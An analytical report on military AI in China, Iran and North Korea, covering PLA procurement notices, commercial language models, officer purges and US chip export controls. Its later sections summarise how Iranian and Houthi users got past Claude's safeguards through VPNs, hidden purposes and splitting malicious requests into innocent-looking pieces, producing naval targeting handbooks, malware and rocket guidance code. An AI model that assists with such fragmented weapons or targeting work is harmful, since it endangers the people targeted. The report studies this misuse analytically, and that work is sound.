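PLA doctrine treats information as the decisive element in modern war. The Pentagon thinks China's main theory of warfare is probably "system destruction warfare". The idea is that a modern force depends on the links between its sensors, command posts and weapons, so an attacker who destroys the most important of these can paralyse it while most of its ships and aircraft are intact. Under a related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, AI would find the weak points in the opponent's system and help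 to strike them.

Targeting a moving ship is difficult without AI because the evidence is scattered and soon out of date. An aircraft carrier can travel 50 kilometres in the hour after a satellite photographs it. The PLA would have to find the carrier among many images, match it with radar and radio signals, and send its position to a missile unit before it moved too far.

The PLA's networks become more attractive targets as it depends on them more. The Philadelphia think tank FPRI (2025) argues that American and allied forces could exploit Chinese reliance on AI decision models by making conditions change too unpredictably for the models to track.

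### What the PLA asks for

The best public evidence of what the PLA wants is its requests for proposal, a type of procurement notice. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They selected them from a larger set of documents using keyword searches and a language model, translated them with the same model, and then read a large subset themselves alongside the Chinese text. They defined "AI-related" broadly, to include data storage and virtual reality equipment. The study concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and mostly leaves out drones and robots.

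Most of the projects have small budgets, many allow only three to six months for delivery, and none is for a major weapon system. The researchers infer that the PLA is trying many ideas cheaply and does not expect them all to succeed. Unlike Russia's garage workshops, the PLA has no soldiers at the front to judge the results.

Probasco and colleagues state that all the notices are unclassified, so the most secret work is missing. They also say they did not count notices by technique or military task, because many were too vague or covered several tasks at once. Their claims about what the PLA emphasises are therefore impressions from their reading, without percentages to support them. Other researchers would struggle to check these impressions, since the notices are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

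The sea is a clear priority. American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could play a large part in a war over Taiwan. The PLA asked for software that would recognise submarines by their sound, make three-dimensional images of small underwater objects and help torpedoes home in on their targets. To detect a submarine, such software has to distinguish its sound from the ocean's background noise, and temperature and salinity change how sound travels. The PLA therefore wanted data on background noise, salinity and the boundaries between warm and cold water, along with the computing power to process it. It also sought models of normal surface traffic, built from the position signals that most vessels broadcast, so that it could spot unusual movements.

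Much of this would be equally useful to oceanographers or fishing fleets. Probasco and colleagues assume a military purpose because the PLA is the buyer, which seems fair. The requests also match accounts from people who have faced the Chinese navy. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, calls submarine and anti-submarine warfare the PLA's "Achilles' heel".

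American forces rely heavily on satellites, which makes satellites obvious targets for system destruction warfare. The PLA asked for algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit and orientation, to detect when it departs from its usual path, and to let satellites in low orbits observe those in higher ones. These space notices are weaker evidence of an offensive purpose than they look. They were short, some of the "algorithms" may be ordinary orbital mechanics with no AI, and the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object a sensor detects.

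The PLA's requests for decision-support systems ranged from grand strategy to single strikes. For the top leadership, it wanted software that would search news, social media and business data for signs of unrest or political tension and predict how events would develop. For commanders in the field, it wanted systems that match intelligence from several sources to a target's location, and one that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The American military divides targeting into six steps, from finding a target to assessing the damage. Most of the Chinese requests concerned the first three (finding, identifying and tracking). The PLA may leave the choice of weapon and the attack itself to people or existing systems, or it may not advertise for help with those steps.

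The PLA also plans for what it calls the cognitive domain, meaning people's perceptions, emotions and reasoning. In one notice, it requested a deepfake system that could put one person's face on another's body, with a searchable library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. In another, it sought portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. It also wanted detection tools, including four detection models in a single request.

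Many surveillance requests concerned military bases. One was for more than 1,000 cameras and over 250 drones. Others were for tools to recover deleted data from phones, search payment records for signs of gambling, and screen the social media posts of thousands of people. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether these tools would be used on soldiers or civilians, though armies commonly worry about gambling debts among their own staff.

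For cyber operations, the PLA wanted platforms that would lure intruders into decoy systems and trace them to their source. It also wanted to use AI to test encryption methods, probably including MISTY1, a standard that the Japanese government used until 2013. Interest in such an old standard suggests the PLA may have stored encrypted messages that it still hopes to read.

### Military-civil fusion and who wins the contracts

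China's large state arms companies have struggled to develop this kind of technology, so the PLA increasingly looks for it in the civilian economy. Military-civil fusion is the policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. It reverses the emphasis of Deng Xiaoping's policy from 1978, which encouraged arms factories to make civilian goods in order to help the economy and make the factories more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it a pillar of defence policy. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, but their goals for the defence industry seem unchanged.

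*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), an earlier CSET study of the PLA's suppliers, analysed 2,857 award notices for AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. It identified 1,560 winning organisations and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least twice. Almost three quarters of these 338 were "nontraditional vendors", defined as companies that report no state ownership. These vendors won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions, and two thirds of the vendors were founded after 2010.

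Most of the largest suppliers still come from the old defence establishment. Eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions linked to defence. The leading state companies were CETC, which makes military electronics; CASC, which builds rockets and satellites; and Norinco, which makes land weapons.

About 2,090 of the notices gave a price, for contracts worth a total of $535.5 million, or an average of about $256,000 each. The PLA published 1,039 award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20%, while their total value rose by 12.5%.

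These figures probably make private companies look more important than they are. The PLA publishes open requests partly to reach firms it has not worked with before, and the data omit secret contracts, which seem more likely to go to established suppliers. A company also counts as nontraditional as long as it reports no state ownership, and McFaul and colleagues are almost certain that many such companies have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

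They also say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused the pattern. Companies have commercial reasons to want this work, since military sales can bring higher margins than the crowded civilian market, and a small public contract can lead to larger ones that the PLA awards by invitation. Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, fewer than half won anything, so the policy seems to operate largely as a market, at least for small AI contracts. But many requests exclude firms that have operated for less than three years, a rule that would have excluded Project Archangel, the Russian volunteer drone school, in its first years.

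### DeepSeek, Qwen and other commercial models

Language models are probably the easiest technology for the PLA to take from civilian companies, because leading Chinese developers release open-weight models. In a Jamestown Foundation study, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that explicitly called for tools based on models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. This is a small number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, whose computers run mainly on chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei.

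PLA researchers like DeepSeek because it is Chinese and needs relatively little computing power. One paper from the military's National University of Defense Technology states that training DeepSeek takes about 40% less energy than training models of GPT-4's class. Another paper puts DeepSeek at about an eighth of GPT-4's size and concludes that it can run on drones. These claims deserve some suspicion. For example, specialists at an army artillery academy consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small unmanned platforms and recommend V3 as more compact, although DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the two full models are the same size.

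Some of the same specialists report that V3 sometimes gives unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence research institutes found that response times varied, that results were hard to reproduce on a disrupted network, and that the tests were too small to support firm conclusions. Others worry that enemies could manipulate openly available models, or that commanders could not explain how a model had reached a lethal recommendation.

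Reuters independently reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records for a report that the Taipei Times carried in October 2025. It found a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek, but only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Norinco had unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle that can drive itself on support missions at 50 kilometres an hour. Beihang University had applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to attack other drones and light aircraft.

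Reuters could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders or whether all the products existed. It also could not confirm Cheung's claim that the PLA was turning to contractors that use only Chinese hardware, and it found continuing demand for Nvidia chips despite American export controls. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours, which Reuters could not verify either. Even if the claim is true, speed is a poor measure of a planning tool because the assessments may be bad.

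On 20 November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published further evidence in a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Most of the inquiry concerned American companies' use of Chinese models, but investigators also examined PLA purchasing records (Select Committee on the CCP, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026) describes the notices they found. In October 2024 the PLA sought GLM models, from the Beijing company Zhipu, for an office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support work with both Qwen and DeepSeek. A request in May named four model families, including Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax, and required them to run on a military network with no internet connection. In July the PLA asked for a model to help with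 medical records, and for DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" on a cyber range, a training ground for hacking.

The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. But the range of settings, from offices and clinics to command systems and cyber training, suggests that language models are becoming ordinary equipment for the PLA, or at least that many of its units want them.

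The PLA, like any other user, can use a model whose weights are public without the developer's help. Airbnb told the same investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on computers in the United States and has never paid a Chinese model developer. A notice that names DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence of the company's own conduct. The US State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, but the notices alone cannot prove this.

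The committees have more direct evidence on Zhipu. They reported that people associated with a PLA signals intelligence and hacking unit had visited the company's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. A hacking unit would be interested in such a model, but it could download the weights without visiting the company. Visits would make more sense if it wanted help adapting a model or early access to the next one. Both committee chairmen want tighter restrictions on Chinese AI, and outsiders cannot judge all the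 evidence because the report has a classified annex.

### Beijing's declared policy

The Chinese defence ministry did not respond when Reuters asked about its use of AI, and neither did DeepSeek or Norinco. But the government's general aim is public: its 2017 national AI plan called for AI to support military command, war games and defence equipment.

China has demonstrated that it can destroy a satellite in orbit, and American intelligence agencies say that it has weapons intended for American and allied satellites. Beijing, however, says that it has always advocated the peaceful use of outer space and opposes an arms race there.

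Chinese defence leaders have also publicly committed to human control over weapons. The *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, often repeats this commitment. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. In 2018, 45 articles stated that a human commander must make the final decision when AI is in use, and in 2025, 153 did. Lim takes this as a strengthening commitment, but much of the rise reflects the newspaper's growing coverage of AI. Its AI-related articles increased from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share affirming the commander's authority rose from about 5% to 6%.

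The policy also leaves more room for autonomous weapons than it may appear to. The *PLA Daily* accepts that a commander may delegate limited autonomy to a machine while keeping the power to intervene. A drone that chose its own targets within an area set by a commander could meet that condition if the commander could still call it off. Reuters saw two dozen tenders and patents for drones that would recognise and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention.

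### An army without recent experience of war

China "performed relatively poorly" in its last major war, the border conflict with Vietnam, according to a CSIS assessment quoted in *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026). *美智庫細數中國6大軟肋 CSIS：解放軍「和平病」削弱實戰能力* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the same research, notes that most PLA officers have never seen combat. Xi and Chinese analysts call the effects of this inexperience "peace disease".

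The PLA's lack of combat also leaves it short of data for AI, which it tries to make up for by studying the war in Ukraine. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how Chinese analysts spot innovations there and how the PLA uses the lessons in training and procurement. One of the notices in the CSET study was for software to rapidly translate Ukrainian documents and images. The PLA can learn from the war which kinds of drone work, but not how its own software would perform against Taiwanese or American jamming.

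Jones and colleagues interviewed military personnel from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had encountered the PLA directly. They expect the PLA to have trouble with dynamic targeting, or quickly finding and striking targets that were not in the plan. They also doubt that its army, navy, air force and missile forces could fight well together in a major war. The PLA has set up standing joint commands, but its command habits are slower to change. Each unit has a military commander and a political commissar, who may disagree or delay a decision in battle.

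Jones and colleagues looked for the PLA's weaknesses because they thought other analysts concentrated too much on its strengths, and they note that any military would struggle in a war between major powers. Culver, Czin and Hass (2026), in *Is China's military as strong as it looks*, describe the PLA as technologically advanced and "highly lethal". Both assessments may be right, since an army can have excellent missiles but inexperienced officers.

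Xi has also removed many of the officers who had experience. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. They were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Only one of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 remained, and he was a specialist in party discipline who had never commanded troops in the field. In August Liu's post, which is central to operational planning, was still vacant, and by one estimate barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had a permanent holder.

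Official newspapers accused the two men of corruption, undermining Xi's authority and holding back the modernisation goals for 2027, according to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026). Foreign analysts disagree about whether the real cause was military performance or internal politics. Culver and colleagues think Xi mainly wants absolute political control. If they are right, he may well keep choosing loyalty over competence.

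### Whether AI can make up for weak officers

Probasco and colleagues find that the PLA regards decision-support systems as a way to compensate for what it sees as weaknesses in its officers. This is plausible, because software that combines sensor data and proposes several courses of action could help an officer who has never commanded a battle. It could also speed up dynamic targeting, which Jones and colleagues consider a PLA weakness. It could do less to resolve disagreements between commanders and political commissars.

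Officers would also have to trust the software. Direct evidence of what senior officers think is scarce, because they cannot speak freely and the *PLA Daily* prints only what the institution authorises. The newspaper insists on a human commander on the grounds that a machine cannot bear responsibility for war, but its insistence could also reflect distrust of AI, a wish to protect officers' standing, or both. The published doubts about DeepSeek are better evidence of distrust because they identify particular faults, though they come from military researchers, not the generals who would use it.

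Lim argues in War on the Rocks that AI may inherit the weaknesses of the people it is supposed to compensate for. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have reason to exaggerate their units' readiness. Decision-support software draws on reports of readiness, supplies and personnel, so false reports would lead to bad recommendations, which might include a plan to land on Taiwan using vehicles that do not run.

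The Central Military Commission knows that officers falsify reports. In disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025, it warned against "fabricated training results". The *PLA Daily* used the term for data fabrication 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from six in all of 2025. It also often discusses how skewed training data can mislead an algorithm. Lim found well over a hundred articles that discuss AI alongside data integrity, but none that connect fear of the purges with the quality of military data. Chinese officers may not see the connection, or they may be unable to publish it because that would mean blaming Xi.

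The recent purges only partly explain the problem. In March 2025, before Zhang and Liu were purged, FPRI wrote that Chinese intelligence officers were often reluctant to give leaders unfiltered assessments.

Lim concedes that the argument applies much less to systems that learn mainly from sensors, such as software that recognises ships or tracks submarines. Their data comes mostly from instruments, not from officers who may be afraid to report the truth. Dishonesty could still affect these systems later, when somebody has to certify that they work. Jones and colleagues list falsified evaluations and poor quality control among the effects of corruption in the PLA and the arms industry, and a defective ship-recognition program that passed a rigged test would fail in war.

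The PLA could rely less on officers' reports by collecting data automatically, as Russia does with its database of drone strikes. The PLA's requests for surveillance tools suggest that it would have little objection to monitoring its own personnel this closely. But China can only record exercises, which officers can script in advance, whereas Russia records real attacks.

AI therefore seems likely to help the PLA more with finding and tracking targets than with judging what its own forces can do. An overconfident forecast of those forces' performance could do the most damage when China is deciding whether to start a war. A commander who doubted the forecast would bear full responsibility under the PLA's declared policy, and after the purges might find it safer to agree with the AI.

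## Military AI in Iran and North Korea

Iran and North Korea have small AI industries and have been under sanctions for many years, but both have recent experience of war. Iran has fought two wars since June 2025, and thousands of North Koreans have served in Russia's war against Ukraine. China, by contrast, has advanced AI but an army that has not fought for decades. The Iranian and North Korean governments say they are putting AI into their weapons, though much of what outsiders hear about those weapons comes from state media. Anthropic, the American company whose Claude models some Iranians misused, is a better source on how Iranians use AI.

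### North Korea's drones

In November 2024 North Korean leader Kim Jong Un ordered the mass production of attack drones that explode on impact. He watched tests of AI-equipped versions in March 2025, and that September he called AI a top priority in modernising weapons. AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026) attributes these accounts to state media. In late October 2026 Kim attended an exhibition and firing display, where he called for "absolute superiority" in drone technology and said using high-level AI in unmanned weapons should be a top priority. ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026) also covered the event, but both outlets relayed North Korea's own account, so neither report confirms the other.

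"AI-equipped" could mean anything from a simple target lock, like the one on Russia's Molniya, to a program that finds its own target. State media are good evidence of what Kim wants, but not of what his engineers have built.

The photographs from October are slightly better evidence. One appears to show a drone crashing into a military vehicle and exploding, so North Korea probably has a drone that can hit a vehicle, at least under the conditions of a display. The image does not show whether a person was steering the drone or whether it would have coped with jamming. The South Korean military, which tracks launches itself, had said the day before that the North had fired about ten projectiles, including short-range ballistic missiles. Some of the firing was therefore real, but tracking missile launches provides no information about a drone's software.

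Analysts who studied the pictures described a flying-wing stealth drone that North Korea had not displayed before. That shape can make an aircraft harder to detect by radar, but it is unrelated to the aircraft's software. They also saw racks of small drones similar to the American Switchblade 600, which suggests an emphasis on cheap, mass-produced weapons.

The mock targets resembled South Korean K9 howitzers, American Abrams tanks and radar vehicles, and the analysts inferred that North Korea intends to use the drones against South Korean and American forces. If its engineers are developing recognition software, they could also train it on such mock-ups, though it may well then fail to recognise a real tank under camouflage.

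### What the three states exchange

According to South Korean intelligence, North Korea has sent more than 16,000 personnel to Russia since October 2024 and has gained experience of drone, electronic and combined-arms warfare there. Russia and North Korea have both acknowledged the deployment. The doubt is mainly about the numbers and how much the soldiers learned, because South Korea has an interest in how dangerous its neighbour looks.

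Soldiers who have seen jamming bring down drones know which tasks are worth automating, an advantage the PLA lacks. Lim Eul-chul, a professor at Kyungnam University in South Korea, told AsiaOne that North Korea is using lessons from Ukraine and the Middle East to transform its military with drones and AI.

However, experience alone does not give North Korea data to train recognition software. It would need Russia to share either its pilots' video or the software trained on it. The video would be useful because Ukraine also has Abrams tanks.

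Iran's best-known contribution to the exchange is the Shahed attack drone, which Russian factories now build. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, so Iran needed no AI to make this contribution. In return for Iranian designs and North Korean troops, Russia could most usefully give drone software that has worked despite Ukrainian jamming. Russia has few AI chips to spare, given that Sberbank is looking for Chinese ones. Software would also be far harder to detect in transit than a trainload of shells, because it fits on a memory stick. The South Korean statement is about experience and isn't evidence that Russia has handed over AI.

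### Iran's declared weapons

Iran's claims are more sweeping than North Korea's. *From AI-powered missiles to drone swarms* (2026), an article by the state broadcaster Press TV, describes Iran as rapidly adding AI to missile guidance, satellite image processing, coordinated drone swarms and air defence. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Analysts can process satellite images in an office, away from combat, using ordinary computers and freely available software. A swarm has to coordinate in flight while the enemy jams it, and Russia's Kronshtadt, with far more money, never demonstrated the swarm it had promised. The claim about satellite images is therefore easier to believe than the claim about swarms, although Press TV is the source for both.

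Press TV's *Iran reconfigures military capabilities, upgrades Arash drone for battlefield* (2026) reports an army general's statement that Iran has strengthened its forces and upgraded the Arash, a loitering munition (a drone that can circle before it attacks). The upgrade may involve AI, but it may equally be a bigger warhead or a longer range.

In October 2026 Iran's supreme leader called for greater use of AI to strengthen security (The National, *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security*, 2026). The newspaper says the push to bring AI into defence systems sped up after Iran's confrontation with Israel in 2024. The call suggests that AI is a priority for the leadership, and that it may not be satisfied with what it has. Such dissatisfaction would be hard to reconcile with the rapid success the broadcaster described two months earlier.

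### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 and again from 28 February 2026. The National reports that the United States has used AI in its attacks since February, so Iranian commanders have seen first-hand what AI can do in an attack.

In Press TV's *AI failed in enemy’s war against Iran* (2026), a spokesman for the Revolutionary Guards, the force that controls most of Iran's missiles, said that the United States had used its most advanced technology, including AI, and had still failed to overcome Iran's institutional resilience and national resolve. This claim is about the war's political outcome. Software can find targets accurately in a campaign that doesn't bring down a government, so the Islamic Republic's survival is weak evidence that American AI performed badly. The supreme leader evidently didn't conclude that military AI is useless.

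The fighting also killed people whom Iran will find hard to replace. In June 2025 Israel killed several nuclear scientists and the commander of the Guards' aerospace force, which runs the missile programme. The scientists' deaths mainly affect the nuclear programme, and a commander's deputy can take over his role. For military AI, the more serious loss would be engineers who know how a particular missile or drone steers itself, because new software has to work with its guidance system. The army's statement that it has "reconfigured" its capabilities doesn't help outsiders estimate such losses, because Iran would probably say this even if its drone workshops had been destroyed.

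### Foreign chatbots and American warships

Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, but Iranian users got around this with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on accounts that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, describes several Iranian operations in detail.

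One user, whom Anthropic links to Iran without saying who employed them, compiled what the company calls "targeting handbooks" on American naval forces in the region. Claude helped to write a program that collected public information and used it to identify and track naval positions. The material included:

- identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast by transponder;
- scripts for searching commercial satellite images;
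- a list of public websites that exposed naval movements;
- names of American personnel, taken from captions on military photographs.

The user also had Claude list known security flaws in satellite terminals, communications equipment and industrial controls of the sort found on ships.

Schuler (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data* that much of this information was already public and that Claude automated the work of collecting and packaging it. That automation is useful to a state with few analysts. But the method depends on what others publish. A warship can switch off its transponder, and commercial images may arrive hours after the ship has left. The handbooks would therefore be more dangerous to a base or a ship in port than to a carrier at sea. A chatbot also cannot give Iran the satellites and radar that China hopes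 to use to track ships.

Anthropic named neither the user nor the ships, and it does not say whether anyone acted on the handbooks. Its evidence comes from its own records of what users asked for, unlike a state broadcast, an image, recovered hardware or an intelligence statement. Outsiders cannot check those records, and Anthropic benefits from looking vigilant. But Anthropic also admits repeatedly in the report that Claude's safeguards failed, which it had reason to hide.

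Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) reports that North Korean operatives used Claude in schemes to take remote IT jobs at Fortune 500 companies under false identities. A model that writes both code and fluent English helps them in interviews and in the work itself. Most of the wages go to the state, which can spend them on weapons, and hackers may be able to use the employees' logins.

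### Propaganda and surveillance

Anthropic found that three of the Iranian accounts belonged to people working in or for state propaganda institutions. One institution ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. The users used Claude to write campaign plans and manuals, invent personas, and turn official bulletins into posts that seemed to come from independent writers. They worked in six languages and planned to expand to 20.

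During the 2026 war, one of these operations attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including CSIS and RAND. The user behind it also used an American model to write messages in the official voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesperson while the United States was bombing Iran. Anthropic rated the reach of the three operations at three on a six-step scale because channels aligned with the Guards spread the content on several platforms. This shows that the content was distributed, but it is much weaker evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

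Other Iranian users built tools for spying. One user profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora and, separately, disguised malware to make it harder for security researchers to analyse. Two units that Anthropic links with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary security forces spied mainly on Iranians. One analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other made a browser extension that posed as a guide to prayer times and harvested the identities of social media users.

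Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but often helped with the underlying software. Another Iranian user, who was writing malware, found the same weakness. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less reliable when the user split the work into small, innocent-looking pieces.

The account used to write the naval handbooks was also used to design parts of a domestic surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers. One account is weak evidence, but it suggests that the same few engineers in Iran may work for both the police state and the armed forces. If so, any model that writes code for these engineers gives them more time to work on weapons.

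### The rocket cell in Yemen

The clearest case of a poor organisation using a foreign AI model to build a weapon comes from territory in northern Yemen held by the Iranian-backed Houthi movement. Anthropic describes a group there working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of over 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Anthropic does not say that Iran directed the group.

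The rocket's flight computer was the kind found in phones. The group used Claude in place of software engineers to adapt an open-source autopilot to this computer, write the code that estimates the rocket's position and steers it, and simulate its flight. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research, and a third reviewing the code. They hid the purpose of the work and spread it over many sessions. Claude's safeguards blocked many requests, but others got through.

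Then the group test-fired a guided rocket. Within hours the users returned to Claude to ask what had gone wrong, which suggests the test failed. Anthropic found no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

A simulation is only as accurate as its assumptions about the rocket, and a small error in them, such as in how the body vibrates, can make the rocket steer badly even if the code is correct. Finding such errors takes repeated launches with good instruments. Iran has launched many missiles and has engineers who can interpret the results, so the same help from a model would probably be more useful to Iran than to the Yemeni group. The other five weapons cases that Anthropic describes are in China and Russia, but Iranian or North Korean engineers may also have tried to get such help.

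### Models that no company can switch off

Anthropic banned the Yemeni group's accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that works offline and without Claude. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See*, an analysis from November 2026, treats this as a sign of a wider problem. Iran and its allies can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, where no company can monitor requests or end access. The known cases come from users who chose a model whose maker monitored its use, so they may not be representative of Iran's overall use of AI.

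The institute infers this risk from what open-weight models make possible. Its evidence of Iranian intentions includes an August statement by an adviser to the Guards' commander, who said the force had orders to prepare for operations on enemy territory far from Iran. As the institute reports it, the statement does not mention AI. The inference is still reasonable, since the PLA already seeks such models for offline networks. Anyone in Tehran or Pyongyang with enough computing power could run the same weights, including those of Zhipu's exploit-building model.

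Getting enough computing power is a smaller obstacle for Iran and North Korea than it sounds. They almost certainly cannot train a frontier model, but running a downloaded one for a few dozen engineers or hackers takes far fewer chips. Onboard AI needs even less computing power, and a determined buyer in either country could presumably get small Nvidia computers through intermediaries, as Russia does.

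Foreign models and parts therefore give both states low-cost help with programming, translation and analysis, and possibly the onboard computing to control a drone. Iran would still need its own sensors to follow a warship that has stopped broadcasting its position, and its enemies can bomb those sensors. North Korea would still need recordings of thousands of attacks on the kinds of vehicles its drones would have to recognise, which it could get from Russia if Russia is willing to share them.

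## How sanctions and export controls limit computing power

Export controls can hold back a country's AI because very few companies can make the chips that train large models. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that these chips contain billions of tiny transistors and depend on high-bandwidth memory, which is in short supply. Making the most advanced chips also requires machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and according to Kontur, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier. A government with influence over ASML, Nvidia and a few chip factories can therefore keep most of the best AI chips from a rival, but it has much less influence over the many shops that sell small computers for robots.

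### The rules on Russia and China

The United States imposed its main controls on Russia because of an invasion, and its main controls on China because of a fear.

The US export controls on Russia took effect on 24 February 2022, the day the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2022), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required licences for many more goods and said these would be refused, with limited exceptions. It also added two "foreign direct product" rules, one for Russia as a whole and one for Russian military users. These extend American control to goods that foreign companies make with certain American technology. A Taiwanese factory that uses American machines may therefore need American permission to supply a Russian customer.

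The controls on China date from October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covers advanced chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment, and restricts sales for Chinese supercomputers and chip factories. The bureau gave its reasons in the Federal Register (2022), the American government's official journal. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions faster and more accurate, to plan logistics, and to run autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said China was also improving the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons this way. A companion notice in the Federal Register (2022) also cited human rights abuses.

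The rule restricts sales to civilian companies as well as to the PLA. A rule covering only the PLA would have been easy to evade, since the PLA buys much of its AI from private firms and can download models trained by civilian companies. But most of the chips the rule withholds would probably have gone to ordinary commercial uses. Many of the PLA's published requests are for small projects that need little computing power, so the controls matter more for weapons simulation and large language models than for most of what the PLA openly buys.

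### American policy on China at the end of 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security revised its China rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and again in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Policy then became erratic. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

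Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fit under US export limits for China. The US government stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Any performance limit gives suppliers a reason to build a product just below it, and the regulator can then accept the product or move the limit.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a considerably better chip, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. The exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay orders from American customers, and it may ship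 to China no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

In July a senior Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August the Chinese internet companies ByteDance (TikTok's owner) and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the hardware outside the mainland so that Chinese chipmakers could grow, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports. Chinese regulators suggested Hong Kong, which would satisfy both governments'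 rules because it counts as part of China under American export law but lies outside the mainland's customs border.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter. At around $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips. In November it said it had stopped shipping them and forecast no further such sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At the end of 2026, an American licence is available in principle for the H200, but Nvidia is not using it.

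The newest restriction covers the renting of computing power. Chinese companies could not freely import the best chips, and since November 2023 their foreign subsidiaries had also needed a licence, a requirement that the US Bureau of Industry and Security reaffirmed in May 2026, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). But they could rent time on chips that somebody else owned in another country, such as Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will give "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.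 The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals as contestable.

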